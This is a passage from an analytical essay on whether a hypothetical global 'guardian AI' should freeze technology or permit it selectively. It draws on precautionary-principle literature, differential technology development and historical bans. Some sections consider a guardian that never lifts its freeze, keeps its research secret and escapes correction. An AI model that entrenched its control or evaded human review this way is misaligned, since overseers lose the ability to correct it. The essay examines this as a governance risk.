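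Limiting the rule to catastrophes does not by itself solve the problem. The philosopher Neil Manson objected that any precaution might itself cause a catastrophe. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* compares this objection to a familiar reply to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God to avoid the risk of hell. The reply is that, for all anyone knows, God punishes people who believe for that reason. The article adds that Manson was criticizing only one formulation of the precautionary principle, and later versions try to exclude such far-fetched possibilities.

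In 2006, Stephen Gardiner proposed a version called the "Rawlsian core precautionary principle", after the political philosopher John Rawls. It tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, but only when they lack reliable probabilities, when they care relatively little about gains beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and when the other options have unacceptable outcomes. Gardiner also counts only realistic outcomes, which rules out Manson's more fanciful catastrophes.

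This rule can guide a choice when one option has a tolerable worst case. It can therefore support a short freeze if an engineered pandemic is a realistic danger and a natural extinction during those few years is not. A longer freeze makes the natural danger harder to dismiss, and once extinction is a realistic worst case with or without a freeze, the rule no longer favours either option. For anyone who shares Bostrom's view of permanent stagnation, a permanent full freeze also fails the condition about gains.

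Being more pessimistic does not break the tie. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two grounds for pessimism: people may assume the worst because they cannot assign sharp probabilities, or they may give bad outcomes extra weight even when they can. Both grounds apply to the natural virus as much as to the engineered one.

The philosopher Daniel Steel offers a more general test in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He builds each version of the principle from three parts: how bad the harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. He then requires consistency, meaning that a version must not recommend a precaution it also recommends against. He also requires efficiency, which means preferring the less costly of the precautions that pass.

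One version of precaution that Steel favours restricts or phases out any activity that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. Suppose a guardian uses it to ban virology because researchers could plausibly make a weapon. It must then apply the same rule to the ban. The ban fails, because without virology a new virus from bats could also plausibly cause a catastrophe. The guardian could try a milder precaution, such as licensing laboratories and watching them closely, or it could require stronger evidence of harm for both virology and the ban. Under that stricter standard, the ban would pass if good evidence supported the danger of a weapon but not the danger of extinction from a natural virus.

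Steel's test avoids paralysis, and a guardian could apply it. A full freeze would almost always fail the test, unless the standard of evidence was so strict that none of the dangers of going without new defences counted. Selective permission would do better, because the guardian could adjust each restriction until it passed. The result depends heavily on who sets the standard of evidence, though, because a small change to that standard can reverse the verdict. A freeze also makes the test less reliable over time if it prevents people from studying how a catastrophe might happen.

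*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* raises problems for versions of the principle, like Gardiner's and Steel's, that can overrule ordinary cost-benefit analysis. One worry is that such a rule would sacrifice too much for a slight gain in safety. For example, air travel could plausibly cause a catastrophe by spreading a lethal virus around the world, so a guardian AI might stop nearly all flights to reduce that risk slightly.

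Sunstein's own version allows that kind of comparison. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007) recommends precautions against worst-case scenarios, partly because people often underestimate the expected loss from an unlikely catastrophe. The principle can also justify paying extra for safety, as people do when they buy insurance. His 2003 article describes a choice between a certain loss of $20 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble's average loss is slightly smaller, at $19.80, but most people would pay the $20.

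Insurance is worth its price because the premium cannot ruin the buyer. A guardian's ban may be different, because it also leaves people more exposed to other catastrophes. Sunstein therefore still requires regulators to consider the catastrophic risks of the precaution itself. A guardian that did this would no longer be following strong precaution, because it would be weighing one risk against another. It could still choose any of the four designs, depending on its estimates.

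### From regulator to guardian

A global guardian would have one real advantage over a national agency, because a single authority over viruses, crops and asteroids would not have to pass information between separate departments. Wiener thinks that countervailing risks come mainly from dividing responsibility among many institutions, and he cites evidence from hospitals. In a study of over 30,000 patient records in New York, medical care caused an injury in 3.7 percent of hospital stays, and about 72 percent of those injuries did not come from a physician's error. The most important cause appeared to be that different parts of a hospital failed to share information.

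Graham and Wiener reject the idea of a "physician king" who would settle all risk tradeoffs from the centre. Esty thinks they are too cautious and prefers Judge Stephen Breyer's proposal for a small group of experts in the White House to set priorities across agencies. But Breyer's experts would have worked within a democracy that could dismiss them, while a guardian AI might have their breadth of view without that restraint.

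A guardian AI's global reach would also remove a way of finding mistakes. When Sunstein wrote in 2003, Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States was stricter about mad cow disease in beef and blood donations. Such differences let each side learn from the other's results. If one country wrongly bans a vaccine, another may still produce it, but a guardian's ban would apply to both.

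If the guardian is also permanent, its first decisions have to suit conditions that nobody can foresee. Some American agencies review important standards every five or ten years, and Wiener recommends building such reviews into regulation where people expect to learn a lot. A guardian could review its bans too, but the reviews would do little good if the bans covered research.

The difficulty of overruling a guardian matters most when the guardian has missed a side effect. In 1989, the EPA banned most products containing asbestos. Two years later, a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, partly because many of the likely substitutes also caused cancer. Whether or not the judges were right, they could make the agency compare the two risks. A guardian's makers could give a court or an assembly similar power over it, but anyone who captured that body could then remove the guardian's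 protection. If the makers gave nobody such power, people would have to live with the guardian's mistakes until it chose to correct them. Of the four designs, only a temporary freeze guarantees people a chance to change course, provided that the guardian gives up control when the freeze is due to end.

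## The case for selective permission or a temporary freeze

A guardian AI can choose a policy between freezing all technology and allowing all of it. People who favour selective permission or a temporary freeze accept that some inventions are too dangerous to leave unrestricted, but they want the development of new defences to continue.

### Changing the order of inventions

The main argument for selective permission is differential technology development, the policy of putting protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. Bostrom introduced the idea in a 2002 paper on existential risks. The scientist Michael Nielsen quotes and criticizes the passage in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Bostrom thought that nobody could enforce a ban perfectly in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, and that with self-replicating nanobots a single breach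 could be fatal. But he thought people could still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and diagnostics to come early and biological weapons as late as possible.

Nielsen thinks this is too dismissive of imperfect bans, since a front door lock is useful even though a determined burglar can get past it. A guardian AI would also have the surveillance that Bostrom assumed was missing.

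The order of inventions can matter even if people eventually invent everything. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg observes that there is no strong reason vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. He argues that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented massive pandemics in the Americas.

Muehlhauser and Salamon extended the idea from technologies to knowledge in general. They called their version "differential intellectual progress", as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* explains, and they wanted work on AI safety to outpace work on AI capabilities. Sandbrink and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, then turned it into a principle for governments and funders. They separate technologies that increase risk from three kinds that can reduce it:

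- Safety technologies modify the dangerous technology itself. For example, coded locks on nuclear weapons make unauthorized use harder.
- Defensive technologies leave the dangerous technology as it is but reduce the harm it does, as an air filter does with an engineered virus.
- Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk. Some researchers have proposed vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animals, which might stop a virus in bats before it reached people. But a self-spreading vaccine needs a live virus to carry it, and a vaccine without one could do the same job more safely.

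Sandberg concludes from the history of nuclear locks that safety features often fail when people add them late. He says the American military resented the locks, was slow to adopt them, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros.

Sandbrink and colleagues say that their principle works only if people can predict a technology's effects and change when it arrives. They found that both are sometimes possible, and the peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), reaches the same conclusion. In a passage quoted in the forum post *Thinking Out Loud*, they warn that delaying a technology may be difficult unless one actor, or a few that coordinate, leads the field. A guardian would largely remove that difficulty, but it might be no better than a committee at predicting the technology's effects.

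### A worked case from pandemic defence

A simple epidemic model shows what a guardian could gain by permitting defences. Suppose a new virus reaches a population with no immunity, and each infected person infects four others at first. Better air filters halve that number. Rapid tests, with isolation of people who test positive, prevent 40 percent of the remaining infections, and a mediocre vaccine prevents 40 percent of what is left. These figures are invented, but the last column follows from them if everyone mixes evenly.

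| Defences | New infections per case at the start | Share of people eventually infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 98% |
| Filters | 2 | 80% |
| Filters and tests | 1.2 | 31% |
| Filters, tests and vaccine | 0.72 | Close to 0% |

None of these defences has to be very good by itself. They work equally well whether the virus came from a laboratory or an animal, so they lower both natural and human-made risk. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that a technology which helps attackers and defenders equally is neutral for security but may still help against natural hazards. A guardian that considered only weapons would have no reason to permit such a technology, but it might permit it if it also considered natural viruses.

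Filters and tests are easy to permit because they are of little use to an attacker. The vaccine is harder to permit, but without it almost a third of the population in this example catches the virus. A guardian could permit the vaccine work and hold back experiments that make viruses more contagious. Sandberg suggests developing universal vaccines against the whole class of viruses used in such experiments. He also wants companies that sell synthetic DNA to better recognize dangerous orders, because comparing each order with a list of known pathogens is not enough.

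### Can a guardian tell which technologies protect?

One objection is that the same knowledge often has both protective and dangerous uses. In 1955, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that it is never possible to "separate the lions from the lambs". Nielsen quotes him in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) and gives the example of mousepox, which researchers accidentally made lethal. A later version could kill even vaccinated mice, and some people fear that a similar change would work in smallpox.

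Von Neumann's point applies well to vaccine research, where the guardian has to accept some danger or give up some protection. But his "never" is too strong, since an attacker learns very little from a filter or a mask. Nielsen also thinks that people may discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple methods of mass destruction like Bostrom's glass-and-battery bomb. Some might be extremely hard to defend against, whatever else people had invented. A guardian practising selective permission would then have to suppress the whole branch of science that led to the recipe, along with any natural defences it might have produced.

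Even technologies that look purely defensive can be hard to classify. One of Nielsen's examples is the missile shield Ronald Reagan proposed for the United States, which would have stopped incoming missiles, but which many analysts thought would make the country behind it less afraid of retaliation and more willing to strike first. Geoengineering might limit climate change, or it might disrupt the Indian monsoon and endanger the food supply of a large part of the world. In 2002, Bostrom himself listed surveillance and superintelligence among the protective technologies. Nielsen suspects few people would now put superintelligence on that list, and wonders whether opinions follow whichever danger is getting the most attention. If he is right, a guardian with a permanent list would keep acting on the fears its makers had when they wrote it.

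It is also hard to foresee which research will matter. In the 1960s, Pyotr Ufimtsev worked in the Soviet Union on surfaces that do not reflect radar. He was told that the work had no significant military value, and the censors let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to help develop the stealth bomber. Sandberg accepts that such failures are common, but he thinks prediction is easier when a danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. For example, physicists could tell that a nuclear bomb would be far more destructive than a chemical one long before anyone built one. Many familiar technologies meet these conditions, but the conditions would not have helped the Soviet censors foresee how Ufimtsev's work would be used.

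A supporter of strong precaution could therefore argue that selective permission requires foresight that people lack, since people who could reliably pick out the protective technologies would not need such a strict rule. The best reply is that choosing between technologies takes less knowledge than proving one safe. A guardian can reasonably think that an air filter is more likely to save people than to kill them, even if it can't rule out every bad effect. A guardian that permits the filter on those grounds gives up strong precaution, but it loses little if Sunstein is right that strong precaution also forbids the freeze.

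Nielsen wants independent evaluators from different backgrounds to reassess regularly whether a line of work is protective. He also points out that markets already handle some risks well. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed in their first year, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do worse when the harm is slow, spread out or borne by someone other than the customer. A guardian could leave the risks that markets handle well to people, and would then have far fewer technologies to judge.

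For the technologies that remained, a single judge would be an advantage in some cases and a drawback in others. Sandberg notes that when many people can each start a dangerous project, it takes only one mistaken person for it to go ahead. If five funders each have a 10 percent chance of wrongly approving it, the chance that at least one does is about 41 percent, compared with 10 percent for a lone guardian that is no more accurate. A protective project also needs only one funder who sees its value. If each of the five has a 60 percent chance of seeing it, the project goes ahead about 99 percent of the time, while a guardian that recognizes good projects 90 percent of the time blocks one in ten. The guardian could block fewer good projects by intervening only on strong evidence of danger, but it would then let through more of the dangerous ones.

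### Buterin's programme of defence without a guardian

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants many independent developers to keep working, with a focus on defence. In *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), he rejects keeping the world roughly as it is, but argues that the direction of technology matters as well as its speed. He doesn't expect the pursuit of profit alone to lead in the right direction. His programme is known as d/acc, which Bitcoinist spells out as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration".

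In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) reports progress on open-source vaccines and growing interest in healthy indoor air, both of which would help against a natural virus. By then he was also saying that accelerating good technologies was not enough, and he wanted liability rules and regulation too.

Buterin is most confident about computer security, which he thinks naturally favours defenders. In September 2026, CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reported his argument that an AI that can prove hard theorems could also prove that a program is secure. He admitted that a definition of "secure" can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important. Biology looks less promising for defenders, because nobody can rewrite the human body and prove that no virus will infect it.

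Vitalik Buterin accepts some restrictions. In October 2026, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, he supported the Chinese company Moonshot AI when it left advanced hacking skills out of a model's training data. This is a small-scale form of selective permission, without a guardian to enforce it. He said the world needed as much time as possible to repair old code, and that restricting what people may do with AI was much less harmful than restricting who may use it.

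Buterin is much more critical of a general halt. Dobler's *Vitalik Buterin warnt* (2026) reports that he considers slowing AI hopeless and worries about safety that protects only a few. On 1 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* described his objections to what he calls Plan C, in which safety-minded laboratories would gain a lead over less trusted rivals and then push for a worldwide halt. He thinks this could put power in a few hands and make even those laboratories distrust one another. He would rather spread defensive capacity widely and give more people access to AI models that anyone can download.

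Plan C is close to a temporary freeze imposed by whoever gets ahead, so the question of who controls a guardian is at least as serious there. But Buterin's alternative depends on defences keeping up with attacks. Open access also helps attackers, and if somebody found one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin, well-equipped volunteers might have no way to stop its use.

### Letting only the guardian do research

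With guardian-only research, the guardian doesn't have to decide which human research to allow. This is also the strongest answer to the objection that a freeze leaves humanity with old defences, because the guardian can develop new ones without publishing the dangerous knowledge behind them. It could study how a bat virus might become lethal, design a vaccine and release only the vaccine. People who wanted to destroy civilization would learn little from the vaccine, though a capable laboratory might still infer something about the virus.

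In 2002, Bostrom expected superintelligence to speed up work on defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen objects that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, although he now thinks that using it for protective research may be essential. A guardian that kept its methods secret would avoid much of his objection.

Because of the same secrecy, nobody can independently check the guardian's work. People could still test a vaccine by comparing how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill. But they could not do this for a defence against something that has never happened, and they would have trouble noticing a danger that the guardian had never investigated. Sandberg suggests that some risks may be beyond even a superintelligence. Humans are far more intelligent than other animals, he says, but their own inventions often surprise them.

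A second AI could review the first, but it would add little if it had the same blind spots. Human reviewers would be more independent, but they would need working laboratories and students to stay competent, and the design would start to resemble selective permission. Without those laboratories and students, people would gradually lose the ability to replace the guardian.

### When a temporary freeze would end

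A temporary freeze does not need to solve these problems forever, but it needs a way to end. The guardian's makers could set a date, as Goertzel did with his 200-year limit. A date is easy to check but unrelated to the danger, since the defences might be ready after 30 years or still missing after 300.

The makers could instead specify a condition for ending the freeze. For nanotechnology, Bostrom wanted defences in place before many independent powers could attack. A guardian could lift its ban on virus engineering once filters, tests and vaccines could reliably keep new infections from the virus in the table below one per case. Cities could practise using these defences against ordinary influenza every winter and measure the result. But somebody would have to develop the defences during the freeze, so a ban that covered the guardian as well as people could prevent the condition from being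 met.

Goertzel's proposal has a similar difficulty. His nanny AI must eventually hand over control to a more intelligent AI, but he also expects it to spot and stop any new technology smarter than itself. Its orders could be read as forbidding people to build its successor, so the nanny's makers would need to write in a clear exception.

A guardian whose only goal is to prevent catastrophe may never end a freeze, even if the condition for ending it is well chosen. If it looks only one year ahead, ending the freeze will almost always seem dangerous, because people could misuse a new technology within months while new defences might take decades. It would therefore postpone the end every year. A longer horizon would help, depending on how the risks of delay add up. But a guardian that did its own research might still see no reason to let people resume theirs, because the other benefits of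 new technology do not count towards its goal. No test could satisfy a guardian that required proof that people would never misuse a technology.

The makers could give the guardian a reason to lift its ban by having it count lost benefits as harm, though they would have to decide how much risk to accept for those benefits. They could also make the freeze expire unless a large majority voted to renew it. That would take the decision away from the guardian, but voters who had never known free research might keep renewing the freeze out of habit. A more gradual approach would be to reopen one field at a time and watch what happens. This could work for a new crop or engine, but an escaped virus could spread around the world before the guardian reimposed the ban.

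## What past bans and delays cost and what they saved

Nobody has tried a worldwide freeze, but governments have banned or delayed many individual technologies, and researchers have estimated how many people some of these decisions killed or saved. Two nuclear shutdowns probably caused thousands of early deaths, while a slow drug review probably spared thousands of American children from severe birth defects.

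### Two nuclear shutdowns

After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi power station in March 2011, Japan's other nuclear plants stopped one after another, and utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 working paper, the economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi traced the effect on electricity prices and deaths. Some regions had relied on nuclear power more than others, so prices rose by different amounts, up to 38 percent. Where electricity became more expensive, people used less of it, and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated about 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 large cities with 28 percent of the country's population. At the same rate, the whole country would have had about 4,600 extra deaths.

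They concluded that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident. That comparison is not a fair test of the shutdown, which came too late to prevent the accident. The 4,600 deaths should instead be weighed against the chance that another Japanese reactor would have failed in those years, which is hard to estimate for a country that had just been through a magnitude 9 earthquake.

After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Germany closed almost half of its reactors at once and planned to close the rest by 2022, although its earthquakes are much weaker than Japan's. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) applied machine learning to hourly power plant records to estimate how the closures changed electricity production. Coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The paper put the cost to society at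 €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution. An earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), estimated about $12 billion and 1,100 deaths a year. The deaths were calculated rather than counted, so the total depends on how well the model predicts what the coal plants would have done without the closures and how harmful their smoke is.

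Jarvis and colleagues say that policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the risk or cost of a nuclear accident to think the phase-out worthwhile. A rough calculation supports them. If a severe accident would cost €300 billion, the closed reactors would have needed a 1 to 2.7 percent chance of one each year, or about one every 40 to 100 years, to justify a cost of €3 billion to €8 billion a year. The world, with more than 400 reactors, has had two accidents on that scale since the 1950s, at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

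These studies are good evidence that a precaution can kill people, but a guardian's ban on new technology would work differently. Japan and Germany gave up a technology they were already using and went back to an older, dirtier one, so the harm began almost immediately. A ban on virology might do no visible harm for centuries and then prove catastrophic within a single year. A guardian that checked its bans against yearly death rates would detect immediate harm like Japan's and Germany's but miss this delayed kind.

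### Approving drugs too quickly or too slowly

Drug regulation is probably the closest thing to strong precaution in ordinary use. An American company may not sell a new drug until it has satisfied the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. The agency can make two mistakes: it can approve a bad drug or reject a good one. If *q* is the chance that a new drug is bad, the expected harm from both mistakes is

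*q* × *α* × *A* + (1 − *q*) × *β* × *B*

Here *α* is the chance of approving a bad drug and *A* is the harm that follows, while *β* is the chance of rejecting a good drug and *B* is the harm of going without it. For a trial of a given size, a stricter test lowers *α* but raises *β*.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, used American data on the harm each disease does to look for the approval threshold, *α*, that minimizes total harm. The usual threshold allows a 2.5 percent chance that an ineffective drug will pass. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, the working-paper version put the best threshold at 27.9 percent. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it found 2.5 percent too lenient.

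Suppose a trial would miss a good drug 20 percent of the time at the usual threshold. By standard statistics, raising the threshold to 27.9 percent would cut this to just over 1 percent, although many more useless drugs would pass. The decision model doesn't count people who died waiting for a drug, and its results depend on how much harm its authors assign to each mistake.

A guardian using selective permission could apply the same formula to new technologies. Both *A* and *B* might then include extinction, but strong precaution in effect treats *B* as zero.

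The FDA's most famous delay was a success. In September 1960, an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative available in West Germany since 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. By the end of 1961, doctors in West Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to missing or shortened limbs in newborns. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases were in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. West Germany, with less than a third of the American population, had several thousand cases, so a quick approval could plausibly have harmed 10,000 American children.

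Kelsey's delay did little harm, since patients already had other sedatives. It worked because evidence of birth defects arrived while she waited, but that evidence came from countries that had allowed the drug. If every country had waited, those birth defects would not have happened, and researchers would have needed the right animal tests to discover the danger.

A permanent ban on thalidomide would also have done harm, by keeping the drug from patients it could help. In 1998, the FDA approved it for a painful complication of leprosy, with strict rules to keep pregnant women from taking it, and later approved it for a blood cancer. A temporary freeze could have allowed for these approvals if research into new uses had continued.

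### Replacing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer

Some dangers appear only decades after people start using a technology. Manufacturers introduced chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, around 1930 as safe replacements for refrigerants such as ammonia, which could poison people when they leaked. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that sunlight would break them down high in the atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that led to the phase-out of CFCs.

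The phase-out of CFCs is one of the strongest cases for precaution. In a 2009 simulation led by Paul Newman of NASA, continued growth in CFC use destroyed about two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. Scientists can't observe that outcome, but they have checked much of the chemistry against measurements of the real atmosphere. Many of the replacements for CFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments agreed in 2016 to phase those down as well.

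The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* includes CFCs among its cases of early warnings that authorities did not act on. Defenders of strong precaution can fairly say that the world should have moved faster after 1974, but it is much less clear that strong precaution would have prevented the problem in 1930, when nobody had a reason to ask what a refrigerant would do high in the atmosphere. Only a rule forbidding every imperfectly understood product would have stopped CFCs then, and it would probably have stopped most other new chemicals too.

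The effect of a ban would also depend on when it began. A full freeze starting in 1960 would have left CFCs in use, because they were no longer new, and would have stopped the research that revealed their danger and produced substitutes. The Montreal Protocol worked more like selective permission. It restricted a short list of chemicals and allowed asthma patients to keep using CFC inhalers until companies had developed replacements.

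### How many alarms turned out to be false

Individual cases cannot settle whether precaution usually does good, because each side can choose cases that support its view. Hansen and Tickner (2013), in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter in the second volume of the agency's *Late lessons*, tried to count the cases of needless regulation. They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had described that way. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if authorities had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist.

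Only four of the 88 cases passed. In about a third of the 88, the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain or disputed. Most of the rest were alarms that no regulator had acted on, complaints that considered only one of a product's dangers, or tradeoffs between one risk and another.

| False alarm | What American authorities did | Did they restrict a technology? |
|---|---|---|
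| Southern corn leaf blight, 1971 | Planted extra corn against a disease that did not return | No |
| Swine flu, 1976 | Began vaccinating the population against an epidemic that never came | No |
| Saccharin, 1977 | Required a warning label about cancer | Only by label |
| Food irradiation | Were reluctant to allow it | Yes |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count supports a narrower claim. The 88 cases came mostly from a few critics' lists, so 4 out of 88 measures how often those critics were right, not how often precautionary bans are mistaken. They also count every uncertain case as not a false alarm. If the risks in all of those cases turned out not to exist, and regulators had acted on them, false alarms would make up more than a third of the list. Only food irradiation resembles a guardian's ban, because authorities held back a technology.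 Irradiation also protects people by killing many of the germs that make them ill.

Critics had blamed excessive fear for the halt in American reactor building after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In the chapter, Hansen and Tickner reply that these critics ignored radioactive waste and the high cost of building reactors, and that orders had already fallen sharply before the accident. These points are reasonable, but a full account would also include deaths from the coal that replaced nuclear power, which account for most of the German estimate.

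Acting on a false alarm can still be a sensible decision. In January 1976, a new flu virus made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, so the government set aside $135 million to vaccinate everyone. About 40 million people received the vaccine, some of whom died or suffered side effects, before it became clear that no epidemic was coming. The 1968 flu pandemic had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the economy $3.9 billion. In purely financial terms, the programme was worth trying if it had more than about a 3.5 percent chance of preventing a similar loss.

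One government adviser suggested a milder option, which was to make the vaccine but store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Officials feared that distributing it would then take too long. Stoto (2002), in *The precautionary principle and emerging biological risks*, compares the episode with the slow response to HIV in the blood supply in the early 1980s, and sees in both a tendency to take full action or none. A guardian AI that could only ban or permit whole fields would have the same problem.

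### How often one risk replaces another

Objections to a guardian AI usually concern side effects more than false alarms. Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk‐risk tradeoffs*, examined cases that other writers had presented as risk-risk tradeoffs, in which reducing one risk creates another. Several came from Graham and Wiener's book. They found that only a few of the cases were genuine. Sometimes the new risk never appeared. In many other cases, safer alternatives were available when regulators decided, so nobody had to accept one risk to avoid the other. They concluded that such tradeoffs are not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle, though regulators should always look for them.

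The regulation of bacon is a good example of what Hansen and Tickner recommend. Nitrites prevent botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning, but in the 1970s scientists found that they can also form chemicals that cause cancer. American regulators lowered the permitted amount rather than banning nitrites, and required manufacturers to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the harmful reaction. According to Hansen and Tickner, the nitrite left in cured meat eventually fell to a fifth of its earlier level with no loss of protection against botulism.

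Graham and Wiener (2008) published a comment in the same issue of the *Journal of Risk Research*. Hansen and Tickner (2008) replied in *Putting risk-risk tradeoffs in perspective*, and Graham and Wiener answered again in *Empirical evidence for risk-risk tradeoffs* (2008). Much depends on what counts as a tradeoff. Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner cite a report of women whose ovaries failed after exposure to a solvent. A South Korean electronics factory had adopted it to replace one that damaged the ozone layer. If the factory could have used something safer, the injuries were avoidable, and on a strict definition the phase-out involved no tradeoff. An assessment of what bans do in practice should still include those injuries.

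Regulators may also find it hard to tell which alternative is safer. *Risk-risk tradeoffs* (2016), an article on European regulation, discusses proposals to phase out all chemicals suspected of disturbing human hormones. Expert workshops had found that the alternatives were much less studied, so their effects were even more uncertain. A regulator could easily replace a chemical that has known faults with one that nobody has yet checked for faults.

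The 2008 article's best point for a guardian AI is a reason to allow research, since somebody has to be free to find safer alternatives. A full freeze would prevent this, as it would have prevented the adjustable airbag.

### Mistakes that leave no victims to count

All of these counts have a selection problem. The harm from a permitted product can eventually appear in hospital records, but nobody can observe the benefit of a useful product that is banned, because nobody uses it. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from an American free-market foundation, argues that the FDA is too cautious because the victims of bad drugs get newspaper stories, while people who die for lack of a good drug lie in an "invisible graveyard".

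Suppose a regulator reviews 100 new medicines. Ninety would each save 20 lives a year, and ten would each kill 20 people a year. The regulator can't tell them apart and bans half of each group. The five bad medicines it approves kill 100 people a year, and doctors eventually notice. The 45 good medicines it bans would have saved 900 people a year, but those people die of ordinary diseases. Anyone who studied the regulator's record would find five wrong approvals and no wrong bans, and would probably advise it to be stricter.

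The same problem affects the list of false alarms, because a case qualified only if good evidence of safety appeared later. For the flu and the corn disease, people waited and saw that the danger had not come. Americans kept eating saccharin, and researchers kept studying irradiated food. A ban that ended both use of a technology and research on it would produce no such evidence, so it could never make the list. Economists could measure the cost of closing nuclear plants because the plants had already run for decades.

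Selection can also hide the benefits of precaution. If a ban prevents a disaster, there is no disaster to count, and no study can include a technology that killed everyone. The historical record is therefore little help in judging the risk of black balls, in Bostrom's sense. Not all regulators lean towards caution, either. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes opposition to precaution from businesses worried about short-term costs and from scientists who want very strong evidence of harm. Both accounts can be right, because a drug agency waits for proof of safety, while an environmental agency often has to prove harm. A guardian that followed strong precaution would be more like the drug agency.

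### When the ban covers the whole world

A guardian might well calculate better than these regulators did. It could track every power plant and hospital, give deaths from coal smoke the same weight as deaths from radiation, and ignore lobbyists and frightening headlines. It would probably have seen much sooner that closing German reactors meant burning more coal.

The FDA learned about thalidomide from West Germany and Australia, but if a guardian AI banned a technology worldwide, there would be no other country to learn from. Other countries also softened the effects of some bans. Germany, for example, imported electricity to replace part of what its reactors had produced. No country could do that if the whole world gave up a technology at once.

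A guardian could recover some of the lost evidence by running trials. Under selective permission, it could allow irradiated food in a few randomly chosen regions and compare illness there with illness elsewhere. This would be a better experiment than history usually provides, because countries that choose to adopt a technology tend to differ from the rest in other ways too. During a temporary freeze, the guardian could use such trials to decide which bans to lift first. Under guardian-only research, it could test its own vaccines this way, but it would learn nothing about inventions that people might have made. The method also works only when any harm stays within the trial regions, so it could not be used for a contagious engineered virus, which would spread beyond them.

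## How risk adds up while technology stands still

Past bans lasted for years or decades, but a guardian AI might enforce one for thousands of years. Over that time, even a tiny yearly risk can add up to a large one. Whether this makes a freeze more dangerous than progress depends on whether the risk comes from the passing of time or from new inventions.

### State risk and transition risk

Bostrom made this distinction between state risk and transition risk, which he called step risk, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* illustrates state risk with an asteroid that nobody can deflect. One is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The usual example of transition risk is building the first superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. That danger starts only when the transition starts and doesn't generally depend on how long the transition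 takes, so there is no general reason to hurry or to wait.

EA Forum describes natural risks as typically state risks and some human-made risks as transition risks, and infers that most existential risk comes from moving to new conditions. But human-made risks can also be state risks. Much of the danger of nuclear war, for example, comes from keeping the weapons year after year. A full freeze on technology would prevent new transitions, but the risk from asteroids would remain, and so would the risk from nuclear weapons unless the guardian also disarmed their owners.

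### The survival formula

Let *S*(*t*) be the chance that humanity is still alive after *t* years, and let *h*(*t*) be the hazard rate at that time. Over a very short time d*t*, the chance of survival falls by the hazard multiplied by the chance that anyone is left to face it:

d*S* = −*h*(*t*) × *S*(*t*) × d*t*

Dividing by *S* and adding up all the short intervals from the start, when *S* is 1, gives

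*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *h*(*u*) d*u*)

The integral is the total hazard so far, which is the area under a graph of the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant, the total is *h* × *t*, and the formula becomes *S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*). The table shows three illustrative rates. The lowest is an estimated upper limit on the rate of extinction from natural causes.

| Hazard rate per year | Alive after 100 years | After 1,000 years | After 10,000 years | After 1 million years |
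|---|---|---|---|---|
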